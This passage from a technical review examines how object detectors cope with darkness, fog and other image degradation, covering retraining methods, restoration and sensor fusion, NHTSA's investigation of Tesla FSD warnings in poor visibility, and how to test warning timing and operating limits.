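Vinaykumar and Kamasani tested whether training on moderate darkness helps in deeper darkness. They took the three detectors they had trained on SARD's clean images and trained them further on those images plus one darkened copy of each. The copies had lost 1.60 or 2.94 stops of light. They left the strongest setting, a loss of 4.47 stops, out of training. They then used clean images to choose a new confidence threshold for each detector and repeated all 28 tests in the AegisBench protocol.

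| | Faster R-CNN | RT-DETR | YOLOv11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall at 4.47 stops, before | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recall at 4.47 stops, after | 0.121 | 0.059 | 0.188 |
| mAP50 at 4.47 stops, after | 0.152 | 0.134 | 0.368 |
| Mean change in recall, 24 other corrupted conditions | +0.037 | −0.043 | −0.019 |
| Conditions, of those 24, that lost more than 0.03 | 0 | 17 | 8 |
| Confidence threshold, before and after | 0.96, 0.65 | 0.60, 0.55 | 0.30, 0.30 |

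All three detectors improved on images darker than any they had trained on, so part of the original failure came from a gap in the training data. The best detector still misses four in five people, and Vinaykumar and Kamasani do not consider training on degraded images a fix for real searches.

The effect on recall in smoke, dust, rain and the other corruptions varied by detector. RT-DETR lost recall in most of them, and lost 0.030 on clean images. Faster R-CNN's recall improved on average, but its threshold fell from 0.96 to 0.65. A lower threshold usually raises recall by itself, so some of the improvement may come from accepting weaker detections. Comparing false alarms before and after training would help show whether it does.

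The experiment also lacks a control in which the detectors train for the same extra time on clean images only. Without it, some of the gains and losses outside low light could come from the additional training rather than from the dark images. The experiment retrained each detector only once, and YOLOv11's average loss of 0.019 is small enough that another random seed might reverse it.

On the 300 real night images from VisDrone, the retrained YOLOv11 found 4 of the 759 people, compared with 2 before retraining, a difference that could easily be chance. The gain on synthetic images therefore did not predict performance on these real ones. Synthetic darkness may still be useful for training, since darkened images of SARD's countryside could not prepare the detector for VisDrone's city scenes.

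### Mixing hard examples for pose estimators

AdvMix, the training method that Wang and colleagues proposed with their pose benchmark, searches for image changes that a pose network handles badly. It works as follows:

1. Make two altered copies of a clean training image. One method covers the image with a grid of blank squares, and another applies randomly chosen operations.
2. Pass the original and the copies to a second network, the generator. For every pixel, it calculates how much weight each of the three images should have, and the weighted sum is the mixed image: I_mix = M₀I + M₁O₁ + M₂O₂. Here I is the original, O₁ and O₂ are the copies, and the Ms are the weights.
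3. Run the pose network on the mixed image and measure the squared error between its heatmaps and the correct ones.
4. Adjust the pose network to reduce this error and the generator to increase it, so that the generator produces harder mixtures as the pose network improves.
5. Run the pose network on the clean image too, and penalise it for departing from the heatmaps of a teacher. The teacher is a fixed network of the same design that has already learned from clean images. Its term has a weight of 0.1 and the error on the mixed image 0.9.

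Engineers discard the generator and the teacher after training, so the pose estimator runs as fast as before. Wang and colleagues removed changes to contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness from the random operations because these changes overlap with corruptions in the test.

| Network and test | Clean score, before and after | Mean under corruption (mPC), before and after |
|---|---|---|
| HRNet-W32, COCO-C | 74.4, 74.7 | 53.0, 55.5 |
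| HRNet-W48, COCO-C | 75.1, 75.4 | 53.7, 57.1 |
| HigherHRNet-W32, COCO-C | 67.1, 68.3 | 39.9, 45.4 |
| ResNet-50 design, MPII-C | 88.5, 88.9 | 77.5, 82.0 |

These gains do not reduce accuracy on clean images, but they are modest. Corruption lowers HRNet-W32's average score by 21.4 points, and AdvMix recovers 2.5 of them. With ground-truth boxes, AdvMix raised the model's score from 51.1 to 54.7 under Gaussian noise but only from 43.4 to 44.2 under motion blur, and lowered it slightly under zoom blur.

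Much of AdvMix's benefit comes from its simplest component, the grid of blank squares. In tests with ground-truth boxes, HRNet-W32 reached an mPC of 53.3 with ordinary training, 54.8 with the grid alone, and 55.9 with full AdvMix. On COCO, the teacher added 0.3 points to the clean score and nothing to mPC, but on MPII it raised mPC from 81.7 to 83.9.

An older method repaints training photographs in the style of paintings. This changes their texture but not the shapes in them, so a network learns to rely more on shape, which often survives corruption better. Michaelis and colleagues used it for object detectors in 2019. In the pose tests by Wang and colleagues, training on repainted images alone lowered the score on clean images from 76.6 to 67.5 and mPC from 53.3 to 46.7. Training on both repainted and original images raised mPC to 54.8, and adding AdvMix raised it to 56.5.

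### Averaging the weights of two detectors

A detector for thermal images usually starts from a network that learned from colour photographs, because large thermal collections are scarce. Further training on thermal images, called fine-tuning, raises its score on ordinary thermal images but can make it less robust. In 2025, Medeiros, Belal and colleagues, in *WiSE-OD*, proposed averaging the two networks:

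θ = (1 − λ)θ_colour + λθ_thermal

Each θ is the full list of a network's weights, and λ is usually 0.5. The averaged network works because fine-tuning started from the colour network, so each weight has a counterpart with a similar role. Averaging two unrelated networks would usually produce a useless one. Averaging needs no further training, and the averaged network runs as fast as a single detector.

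The table shows mAP50 for Faster R-CNN on LLVIP, a collection of thermal surveillance images, with corruptions at the highest severity. "Head only" means fine-tuning changed only the last part of the network, which turns features into boxes.

| Images | Colour network | Fully fine-tuned | Head only | Average (WiSE-OD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered thermal | 71.2 | 93.7 | 91.8 | 96.1 |
| Fog | 59.6 | 50.9 | 87.1 | 84.5 |
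| Motion blur | 26.4 | 78.3 | 77.2 | 86.8 |
| Low contrast | 47.5 | 0.0 | 51.5 | 10.6 |
| Mean of 14 corruptions | 41.0 | 56.4 | 71.0 | 75.1 |

Averaging adds nearly 19 points to the fully fine-tuned network's mean score under corruption. Fine-tuning only the head adds nearly 15, so most of the benefit comes from preserving what the colour network had learned. Averaging also cannot restore a detector's performance when one of its two parts has failed completely, as under low contrast. Setting λ to 0.2, which gives more weight to the colour network, raises the low-contrast score to 50.6, so no single λ suits every corruption.

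The synthetic fog in this test provides little evidence about real fog, because the software that makes it was written for colour photographs. Medeiros and colleagues therefore also trained four detectors on daytime thermal images from another collection, M3FD, and tested them on real images taken in other conditions. The table gives mAP first for the fine-tuned detector and then for the average.

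| Detector | Fog | Rain | Night | Indoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 66.2, 74.2 | 13.8, 14.9 | 29.4, 27.9 | 33.2, 33.9 |
| FCOS | 65.9, 73.0 | 10.7, 13.0 | 27.9, 21.6 | 31.7, 33.7 |
| RetinaNet | 67.7, 73.6 | 13.5, 13.7 | 27.3, 25.8 | 32.9, 32.8 |
| YOLOv8n | 70.3, 77.5 | 21.7, 32.5 | 36.6, 43.7 | 38.5, 38.7 |

All four detectors gained 6 to 8 points in fog. YOLOv8n also gained 10.8 points in rain and 7.1 at night, but the other three gained at most 2.3 points in rain and all did worse at night. Medeiros and colleagues say that the method improves results consistently, but the rain and night gains they cite are only for YOLOv8n.

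### Restoring the image before detection

Software could remove fog from an image or brighten it before passing it to a detector that works well on clean images. This amplifies noise along with contrast, and a restoration network may replace lost detail with plausible but wrong detail based on its own training images. In principle, a detector trained on foggy images can learn to use the information that remains in them without this step.

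Comparing image restoration with training on degraded images requires at least two detectors, one trained on clean images and one on foggy images, each run on both foggy and restored images. Pouladi and colleagues did this for drones in synthetic fog. They compared four restoration methods by how closely the output matched the original clean image, then used the best one, DehazeFormer, in the detection and tracking tests. Training with fog gave the most consistent improvement. Restoration helped most when the detector had been trained only on clean images, and better restoration did not improve detection proportionally. The conditions favoured restoration because the restoration networks had been trained on pairs of clean and foggy images made by the same software as the test fog.

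In 2024, Gupta and colleagues compared training on real bad weather, training on synthetic weather, and image restoration. According to *Task-Sensitive Geometry of Representation Transfer for Object Detection under Image Degradation* (2026), they similarly found that visually restored images did not necessarily give the best detection.

The detector's training may explain much of the variation in detection accuracy between restoration methods. *Remote Sensing Image Dehazing* (2026), a review, applied several dehazing methods to hazy drone images. The accuracy of a Faster R-CNN trained on clear images varied noticeably with the method. The differences were much smaller when the detector was trained on dehazed images. This suggests that a restoration method can help or harm a fixed detector partly by making images more or less like its training images.

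Some results favour restoration. *ADAM-Dehaze* (2025) adjusts its processing to the density of the fog and reports a mean mAP of 0.57 on RTTS, a set of real hazy images, which is higher than that of the other dehazing methods it was compared with. This shows that the choice of dehazing method matters, but not that dehazing is better than training on fog. The YOLOv8m that Chen and colleagues trained on real bad weather scored an mAP50 of 0.63 on RTTS without dehazing, although the detectors and test procedures differ.

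Restoration can also make detection worse when images are already clear. Kumar and Chadha (2025), in *From Fog to Failure*, used a small detector to find regions of interest, dehazed those regions and passed the result to a larger detector. This improved performance in fog but lowered it on clear images. A system that restores images therefore needs a reliable way to decide when to do so, and tests of the system should include clear weather.

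Restoration is most useful when engineers cannot retrain the detector, for example because a supplier provides it as a finished product. If they can retrain it, they can also tune the restoration and the detector together for the best detection score rather than the best-looking image. Pouladi and colleagues cite ERUP-YOLO, a 2025 detector tuned this way, which is reported to be more robust in fog and low light.

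### Adapting to unlabelled images

Real bad-weather images are easier to collect than to label. Domain adaptation uses them without labels, often with two copies of a detector called the teacher and the student:

1. Train a detector on labelled clear images and copy it.
2. Run the teacher on unlabelled foggy images and keep its most confident boxes as pseudo-labels.
3. Train the student on these, usually with further changes to the images, while it also continues to train on clear ones.
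4. Move the teacher's weights slightly towards the student's, and repeat.

Step 2 is the weak point. If the teacher finds 39 of 100 people in smoke, as YOLOv11 did in AegisBench's strongest setting, the student learns that those 39 are people and may learn that the other 61 are background. If the teacher finds nobody, as in the strongest low-light setting, the student has nothing to learn from. Adaptation is therefore most likely to work where the detector already works fairly well.

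*Teaching in adverse scenes* (2025) studies drone images and identifies low-quality pseudo-labels as a major problem. To address this, its method adjusts the confidence threshold during training. A lower threshold keeps more pseudo-labels of real people but also more false ones. The method reportedly improves accuracy in bad weather without extra labels.

Test-time adaptation continues this learning while the system is in use. *FogTTA* (2026) describes a detector that learns from labelled clear-weather images and then adjusts itself to a stream of unlabelled foggy ones. According to *FogTTA*, earlier methods of this kind suffer from noisy pseudo-labels and become unstable in severe fog. Test-time adaptation also complicates safety testing, because a detector that changes during a journey may behave differently from the version that passed the test. A tester would have to run whole sequences,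 such as clear air, fog and clear air again, and check that the detector recovers its original performance.

*Salient Object Detection in Complex Weather Conditions via Noise Indicators* (2025) ranks direct training on bad-weather images first among the three approaches in its review of earlier work. Adaptation and built-in image enhancement often do better than separate restoration, but less consistently than direct training does. This order is plausible because only direct training uses correct labels for the degraded images. Direct training is also the most expensive approach if the images are real.

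### Adding thermal cameras or radar

A different sensor may still pick up a signal that the camera has lost. If a camera misses 30% of people in some condition, a thermal camera misses 20%, and their misses are independent, a system that accepts a detection from either one misses only 6%. But it also passes on the false alarms of both, and misses are rarely independent. Levy Birkental and colleagues mention that when drones closed Gatwick Airport in 2018, dense fog and light rain reportedly made both visual and thermal cameras much less effective. At night the two sensors should fail more independently, because darkness affects only the visual camera.

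The additional sensor also needs its own training data. In the WiSE-OD tests, the colour network scored lower on thermal images. Even detectors fine-tuned on daytime thermal images had a low mAP at night, between 27 and 37. The scenes and the temperatures of objects change at night, so these scores are not enough to identify the cause.

A network that combines sensors has to learn when to rely on each one. If it trains only in clear weather, where the ordinary camera is nearly always reliable, it may depend too much on that camera in fog. Bijelic and colleagues, who collected the early multi-sensor fog dataset, showed that fusion can still improve detection in bad weather missing from the training data, as Pouladi and colleagues note.

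Recent evidence on how much an extra sensor helps is limited. Perez and colleagues tested a camera and a radar separately, and the cars in ADAC's weather hall differed in more than their sensors. Levy Birkental and colleagues cite two 2026 studies that combine thermal and ordinary cameras to detect drones, but neither study varies the fog density. A better test would switch the extra sensor on and off at each fog density, and count false alarms as well as misses.

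### Keeping the test separate from the training

A model trained on the same corruptions used to test it can score well without becoming robust to others. Wang and colleagues showed this by training HRNet-W32 on four of their 15 test corruptions: Gaussian noise, defocus blur, snow and low contrast. The table gives their published scores, averaged within groups of corruptions. Shot noise and impulse noise have their own column because they resemble Gaussian noise.

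| Training | Clean | All 15 | The 4 used in training | Shot and impulse noise | The other 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.6 | 53.3 | 52.1 | 53.3 | 53.8 |
| With the 4 corruptions | 75.4 | 56.2 | 59.6 | 60.0 | 53.8 |
| AdvMix | 77.1 | 55.9 | 55.2 | 57.3 | 55.9 |

Training on the four corruptions appears slightly better than AdvMix on the usual average over all 15. But it brings no average gain on the nine unrelated corruptions, where AdvMix adds 2.1 points. Training on the four also lowers the score for JPEG compression from 57.1 to 52.2, and training on snow does not help with fog.

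Held-out corruptions guard against this kind of inflation only if they differ enough from those used in training. Someone who trained a model on Gaussian noise and tested it on shot noise would measure a gain of about 6 points and might wrongly conclude that it had become robust in general.

Testing on held-out severities shows only whether a model trained on mild conditions copes with worse ones of the same kind. AegisBench's low-light experiment does this, but the drone fog study generated its training and test fog with the same program at the same ten densities. Its fog-trained detector could therefore have learned the program's fixed pattern, which is thick in the centre and thin at the corners. Levy Birkental and colleagues kept each video and its foggy copies in the same data split, which prevents the detector from memorising the test scenes but not from learning the fog pattern. They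 could check whether it learned the pattern by testing it on fog that depends on measured depth, and they name such fog and real foggy images as the next steps.

Real images are the strongest check because their degradation was not simulated by a program. A team should use separate sets of them for development and for the final test. If it tries ten ways of augmenting its training images and keeps the one that scores best on 300 real night pictures, part of that method's lead will be luck. The team should then test the chosen model on night pictures it did not use to make the choice, taken in other places and preferably with another camera.

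## Detecting that the camera can no longer see

Every detector tested so far fails at some density of fog or level of darkness. Better training lets detectors work in worse conditions but doesn't remove this limit, so a system also has to recognise when a sensor's input has become too poor to rely on. This is called degradation detection, and it allows the system to warn its user, slow down or stop.

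Confidence scores alone cannot show that the camera can no longer see, because the detector usually outputs no box, and so no score, for a person it misses. The average score can even rise as the view gets worse. Suppose a detector finds four people nearby with scores of 0.9 and six farther away with scores of 0.6, an average of 0.72. If fog hides the six distant people and barely affects the others, the average rises to about 0.9. The number of boxes falls from ten to four, but it would also fall if there were fewer people on the street.

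An operator cannot notice such misses either, so Vinaykumar and Kamasani recommend that search teams not use a detector as their main search method in any condition where its recall is near zero. Operators should know which conditions those are, and the drone should detect them during the flight.

### Ways to check the view

The simplest method is to measure the condition itself. A drone can measure ambient light on board, so Vinaykumar and Kamasani consider a check for darkness to need few resources. Tests of the detector have to establish the light level below which it should not be relied on. On SARD, Faster R-CNN found 88% of people in clean images, 42% after a loss of 1.60 stops of light and 8% after a loss of 2.94. A team that needs 80% recall would have to stop relying on this detector well before the loss reached 1.60 stops, and would need tests at smaller losses to find the limit.

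A light meter does not detect smoke, glare or dirt on the lens. It can also read plenty of light above the trees while the ground below them is dark. A visibility sensor similarly samples only the air around it, so a car could drive into a fog bank at full speed based on a reading from clear air.

Software can instead estimate the quality of the image from its contrast, edges, noise and saturated pixels, or use a network trained to recognise fog and glare. These methods can also detect a dirty lens. But image quality is only a rough guide to what a detector can find. In AegisBench, dust hid more people than smoke of nearly the same contrast, so a contrast limit set for smoke would give no warning in equally harmful dust. An average over the whole image can miss a patch of glare that hides the car ahead. A snowfield has little contrast even in clear air, so it could set off a false alarm.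 A trained network may also fail to recognise a kind of degradation that was missing from its training data.

Comparing the camera with another sensor can reveal a missed detection directly. If a radar tracks a vehicle 60 m ahead and the camera detects nothing in the lane, one of them is wrong. However, on an empty road neither sensor detects anything, even if the camera is blind, so the check gives no warning until an obstacle comes within the radar's range. The check also fails if the same condition blinds both sensors, as when fog blinds two ordinary cameras. Radar echoes from bridges and signs can cause false alarms if the software treats them as vehicles that the camera missed.

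The last method is to check whether the camera still finds something known to be there. A fixed camera could look for posts at 25, 50 and 100 m, and a car could look for lane markings or for signs stored in its map. The landmark should be about as hard to find as the real target. A reflective sign stays visible in headlights at distances where a pedestrian in dark clothes has disappeared, so finding the sign is little evidence that the camera could find the pedestrian. An outdated map or a lorry in front of the sign would cause a false alarm. Suitable landmarks are rare in wilderness, but a search team could lay out a dummy and fly over it from time to time. That would test the detector itself, but would take some flying time.

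The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system responds. A drone that stops searching loses coverage, and in a wide-area search there is often no other coverage. A car that brakes needlessly risks being hit from behind, and if it warns needlessly, its driver learns to ignore the warnings. Because bad conditions are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make a large share of the warnings false. Suppose visibility is poor in 1% of the minutes a car drives, and the system warns in 95% of those minutes and in 1% of the clear ones. In 10,000 minutes, the driver gets 95 correct warnings and 99 false ones.

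### The US investigation of Tesla

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes under the driver's supervision, using only cameras. Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021 and added a degradation detection system through a software update. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether the detection system works.

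NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million vehicles on 17 October 2024. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes that happened after a Tesla with FSD engaged entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, the car killed a pedestrian. That crash happened in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023, according to *Fog, dust, and sun glare are causing Tesla crashes* (Krisher, 2024).

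On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. It now covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, including newer model years, and nine crashes, still with one death. In 2024 the agency described the suspected defect as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. The investigation now focuses on whether FSD fails to detect that its cameras are degraded and warn the driver.

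*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA's closing summary of the first stage of its investigation, reports that in the crashes investigators reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions where the alert was missing or late. In each of these, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

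Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. In March 2026 the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. The update's success rate cannot be estimated from these crashes, although Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* calls the result a failing grade. The nine crashes leave out every drive on which a warning came in time. Even in a random sample, three out of nine would be compatible with a success rate anywhere from about 7% to 70%.

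NHTSA is concerned about the updated system as well as the original. Its opening summary for the engineering analysis, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), also lists six more recent incidents that the agency will examine.

On 2 July 2026 the agency sent Tesla 24 numbered requests in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Several go to the design of the degradation detection:

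- how many training images show fog, glare or dust, and how often the software is right or wrong
- whether changes that reduced needless braking also led to more missed detections
- why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime
- how far FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare

The agency also wants background on an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". It considers the document relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, but the contents are not public, and the title alone is weak evidence of what Tesla knew.

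Tesla generally maintains that FSD cannot drive the car by itself and that drivers must be ready to intervene at all times. The company has argued this to regulators and in court, according to *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026), which covers a separate investigation of traffic violations. Topka (2025), the director of NHTSA's defects office, notes in an email to Tesla that the owner's manuals require drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive.

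A late alert would matter less if drivers always did this, because they would see the fog or the sun themselves. But a driver who sees fog does not know whether the cameras still work well enough in it. NHTSA believes the drivers in the nine crashes may not have realised that conditions had exceeded FSD's abilities, or that they had to intervene. The agency also asks Tesla to account for 15 public statements. In one, Elon Musk replies to a post about FSD's trouble with fog, rain and direct sunlight that it "can operate in all conditions". In another, Tesla claims that FSD can drive in a whiteout. These statements are hard to reconcile with a defence that relies on drivers knowing the system's limits.

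In April 2025, Tesla claimed that "direct photon-counting" removes the effect of glare on its cameras. If this means the network receives raw sensor readings, the method could preserve detail that later processing would discard, but it could not recover detail from a saturated pixel or contrast lost in fog.

Jalopnik quotes Musk as saying he switched off radar because the cameras had become so good that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio. That is an argument against using radar in the estimates that steer the car. Using radar only to check the cameras would not affect those estimates, although it would add false alarms. NHTSA has not concluded that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

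NHTSA also has not concluded that FSD is defective. Its letter of July 2026 refers to an "alleged defect", and its summaries describe concerns raised by the incident data. The late and missing alerts are its investigators' findings about particular crashes, but outsiders cannot check most of the data behind them. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep marked parts of its first answers secret. A later answer has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

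The crash count is also a poor measure of how often the function fails. The agency includes a crash if FSD was engaged at any time in the 15 seconds before impact, so the driver may already have taken over. It has asked for the distance driven in each mode, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. The true number may be higher than nine because gaps in Tesla's data and labelling prevented consistent identification of such crashes.

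Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those on individual crashes, driver alerts and photon counting. No recall or final decision appears to have followed by late November. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still treats the analysis as open in its report on a crash on 13 October. The driver said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility played any part.

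In November, Tesla began releasing FSD version 15 to a first group of users. According to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), this version handles speed better in bad weather and monitors drivers less strictly in the faster driving profiles. Less strict monitoring makes an early warning more important, because a driver who is looking away needs more time to respond.

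### Testing when the warning comes

A test of degradation detection has to measure two things at each severity: whether the detector finds the target, and when the system warns. NHTSA asks Tesla for a series of time intervals that would suit such a test. They run from the moment an obscured area comes into view to the moment the system recognises it, and from there to the alert and to the point at which the system disengages. A tester could proceed as follows:

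1. Drive the car towards a fixed target in clear conditions. Record the distance at which it detects the target, and count any false warnings.
2. Repeat the run with less visibility or light, or more glare, and state each level in physical units.
3. At each level, record the detection distance, the time of the warning and any braking.
4. Find the level at which detection becomes too late or fails, and check that the warning comes at a milder level.
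5. Repeat with a sudden change, such as a fog bank or low sun at the end of a tunnel. A gradual change gives the system more time to respond than it may have on the road.

The required warning time depends on the car's speed. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a warning 2 s before impact leaves 60 m. If the driver takes 1.5 s to react, the car travels 45 m before braking. Braking at 9 m/s² on a dry road, it needs another 50 m to stop, but only 15 m remain, so it hits a stationary obstacle at about 90 km/h.

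To avoid the collision, the driver needs the warning at least t + v/(2a) seconds before impact, where t is the driver's reaction time, v the car's speed towards the obstacle and a the braking deceleration. The table gives this minimum time for a car travelling at 30 m/s and braking at 9 m/s² on a dry road or 6 m/s² on a wet one.

| Obstacle ahead | Road | Driver reacts in 1.5 s | Driver reacts in 4 s |
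|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | Dry | 3.2 s | 5.7 s |
| Stationary | Wet | 4.0 s | 6.5 s |
| Moving at 20 m/s | Dry | 2.1 s | 4.6 s |
| Moving at 20 m/s | Wet | 2.3 s | 4.8 s |

A 2 s warning is almost enough for an alert driver closing in on a slower car, but much too late for one approaching a stationary car. NHTSA's phrase "immediately before the crash" does not specify a number of seconds, so the public documents do not show how far the alerts fell short.

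The system has to give its warning in response to the fog itself, before an obstacle appears. On a wet road, an alert driver needs 120 m to stop for a stationary car, and in fog with 50 m visibility the camera will probably not detect the car from that far away. The test should therefore include runs with no target, to check that the system still gives the warning.

Most fog halls are too short to test a car at 30 m/s. Testers could instead park the car, measure the time between the fog's arrival and the warning, and calculate how far a moving car would travel in that time. They could also feed recorded drives with synthetic fog into the car's software, although a system might respond differently to real fog.

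The results should show how often the detector misses the target without a timely warning, which we can call a silent miss. If R is recall and W is the share of misses that come with a timely warning, the share of encounters with a silent miss is (1 − R)(1 − W). A system with a recall of 0.95 that warns in time for 20% of its misses has a silent miss in 4% of encounters, while one with a recall of 0.80 that warns in time for 95% of its misses has one in 1%. A system that warned constantly would have no silent misses, so testers also need the number of warnings per hour in conditions where detection works. As with detection, a few successful runs are weak evidence.

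### Setting the limits of use

The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as types of road, speeds, light levels and weather. To set it from test results, manufacturers can first choose the performance they need, for example a recall whose 95% lower bound is at least 0.9 at the car's stopping distance. The domain then includes only the severities at which the system met that requirement. Untested conditions stay outside it, and so do combinations such as fog at night if the system has passed only in fog and at night separately.

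The same limit should cover both speed and visibility. Suppose tests show that a car reliably detects a stationary vehicle at 50 m in a certain fog, starts braking 0.5 s later and slows at 6 m/s² on the wet road. It can stop in time from speeds up to about 78 km/h. If denser fog reduces the detection distance to 30 m, that maximum speed falls to about 58 km/h. A car that recognises the change can slow down before it has to hand control back to the driver.

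The limit also needs a margin for errors in detecting degradation. If a detector passes its tests down to a visibility of 80 m, but the car's estimate of visibility can be 25% too high, the system should stop relying on the detector when the estimate falls to 100 m. If the car cannot recognise a condition, the manufacturer cannot rely on the car to stay within the limit, and must either depend on the driver or rule out use wherever that condition is likely.

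A car should make it obvious when it leaves its domain, as the Subaru did in ADAC's fog and the BYD did not. Tesla's public statements describe a domain with hardly any limits. In one statement on NHTSA's list, Tesla claims that FSD "isn't limited to select highways or specific conditions". The agency has requested detection distances for fog, smoke and glare, which could support such a claim or show where the limits should be.
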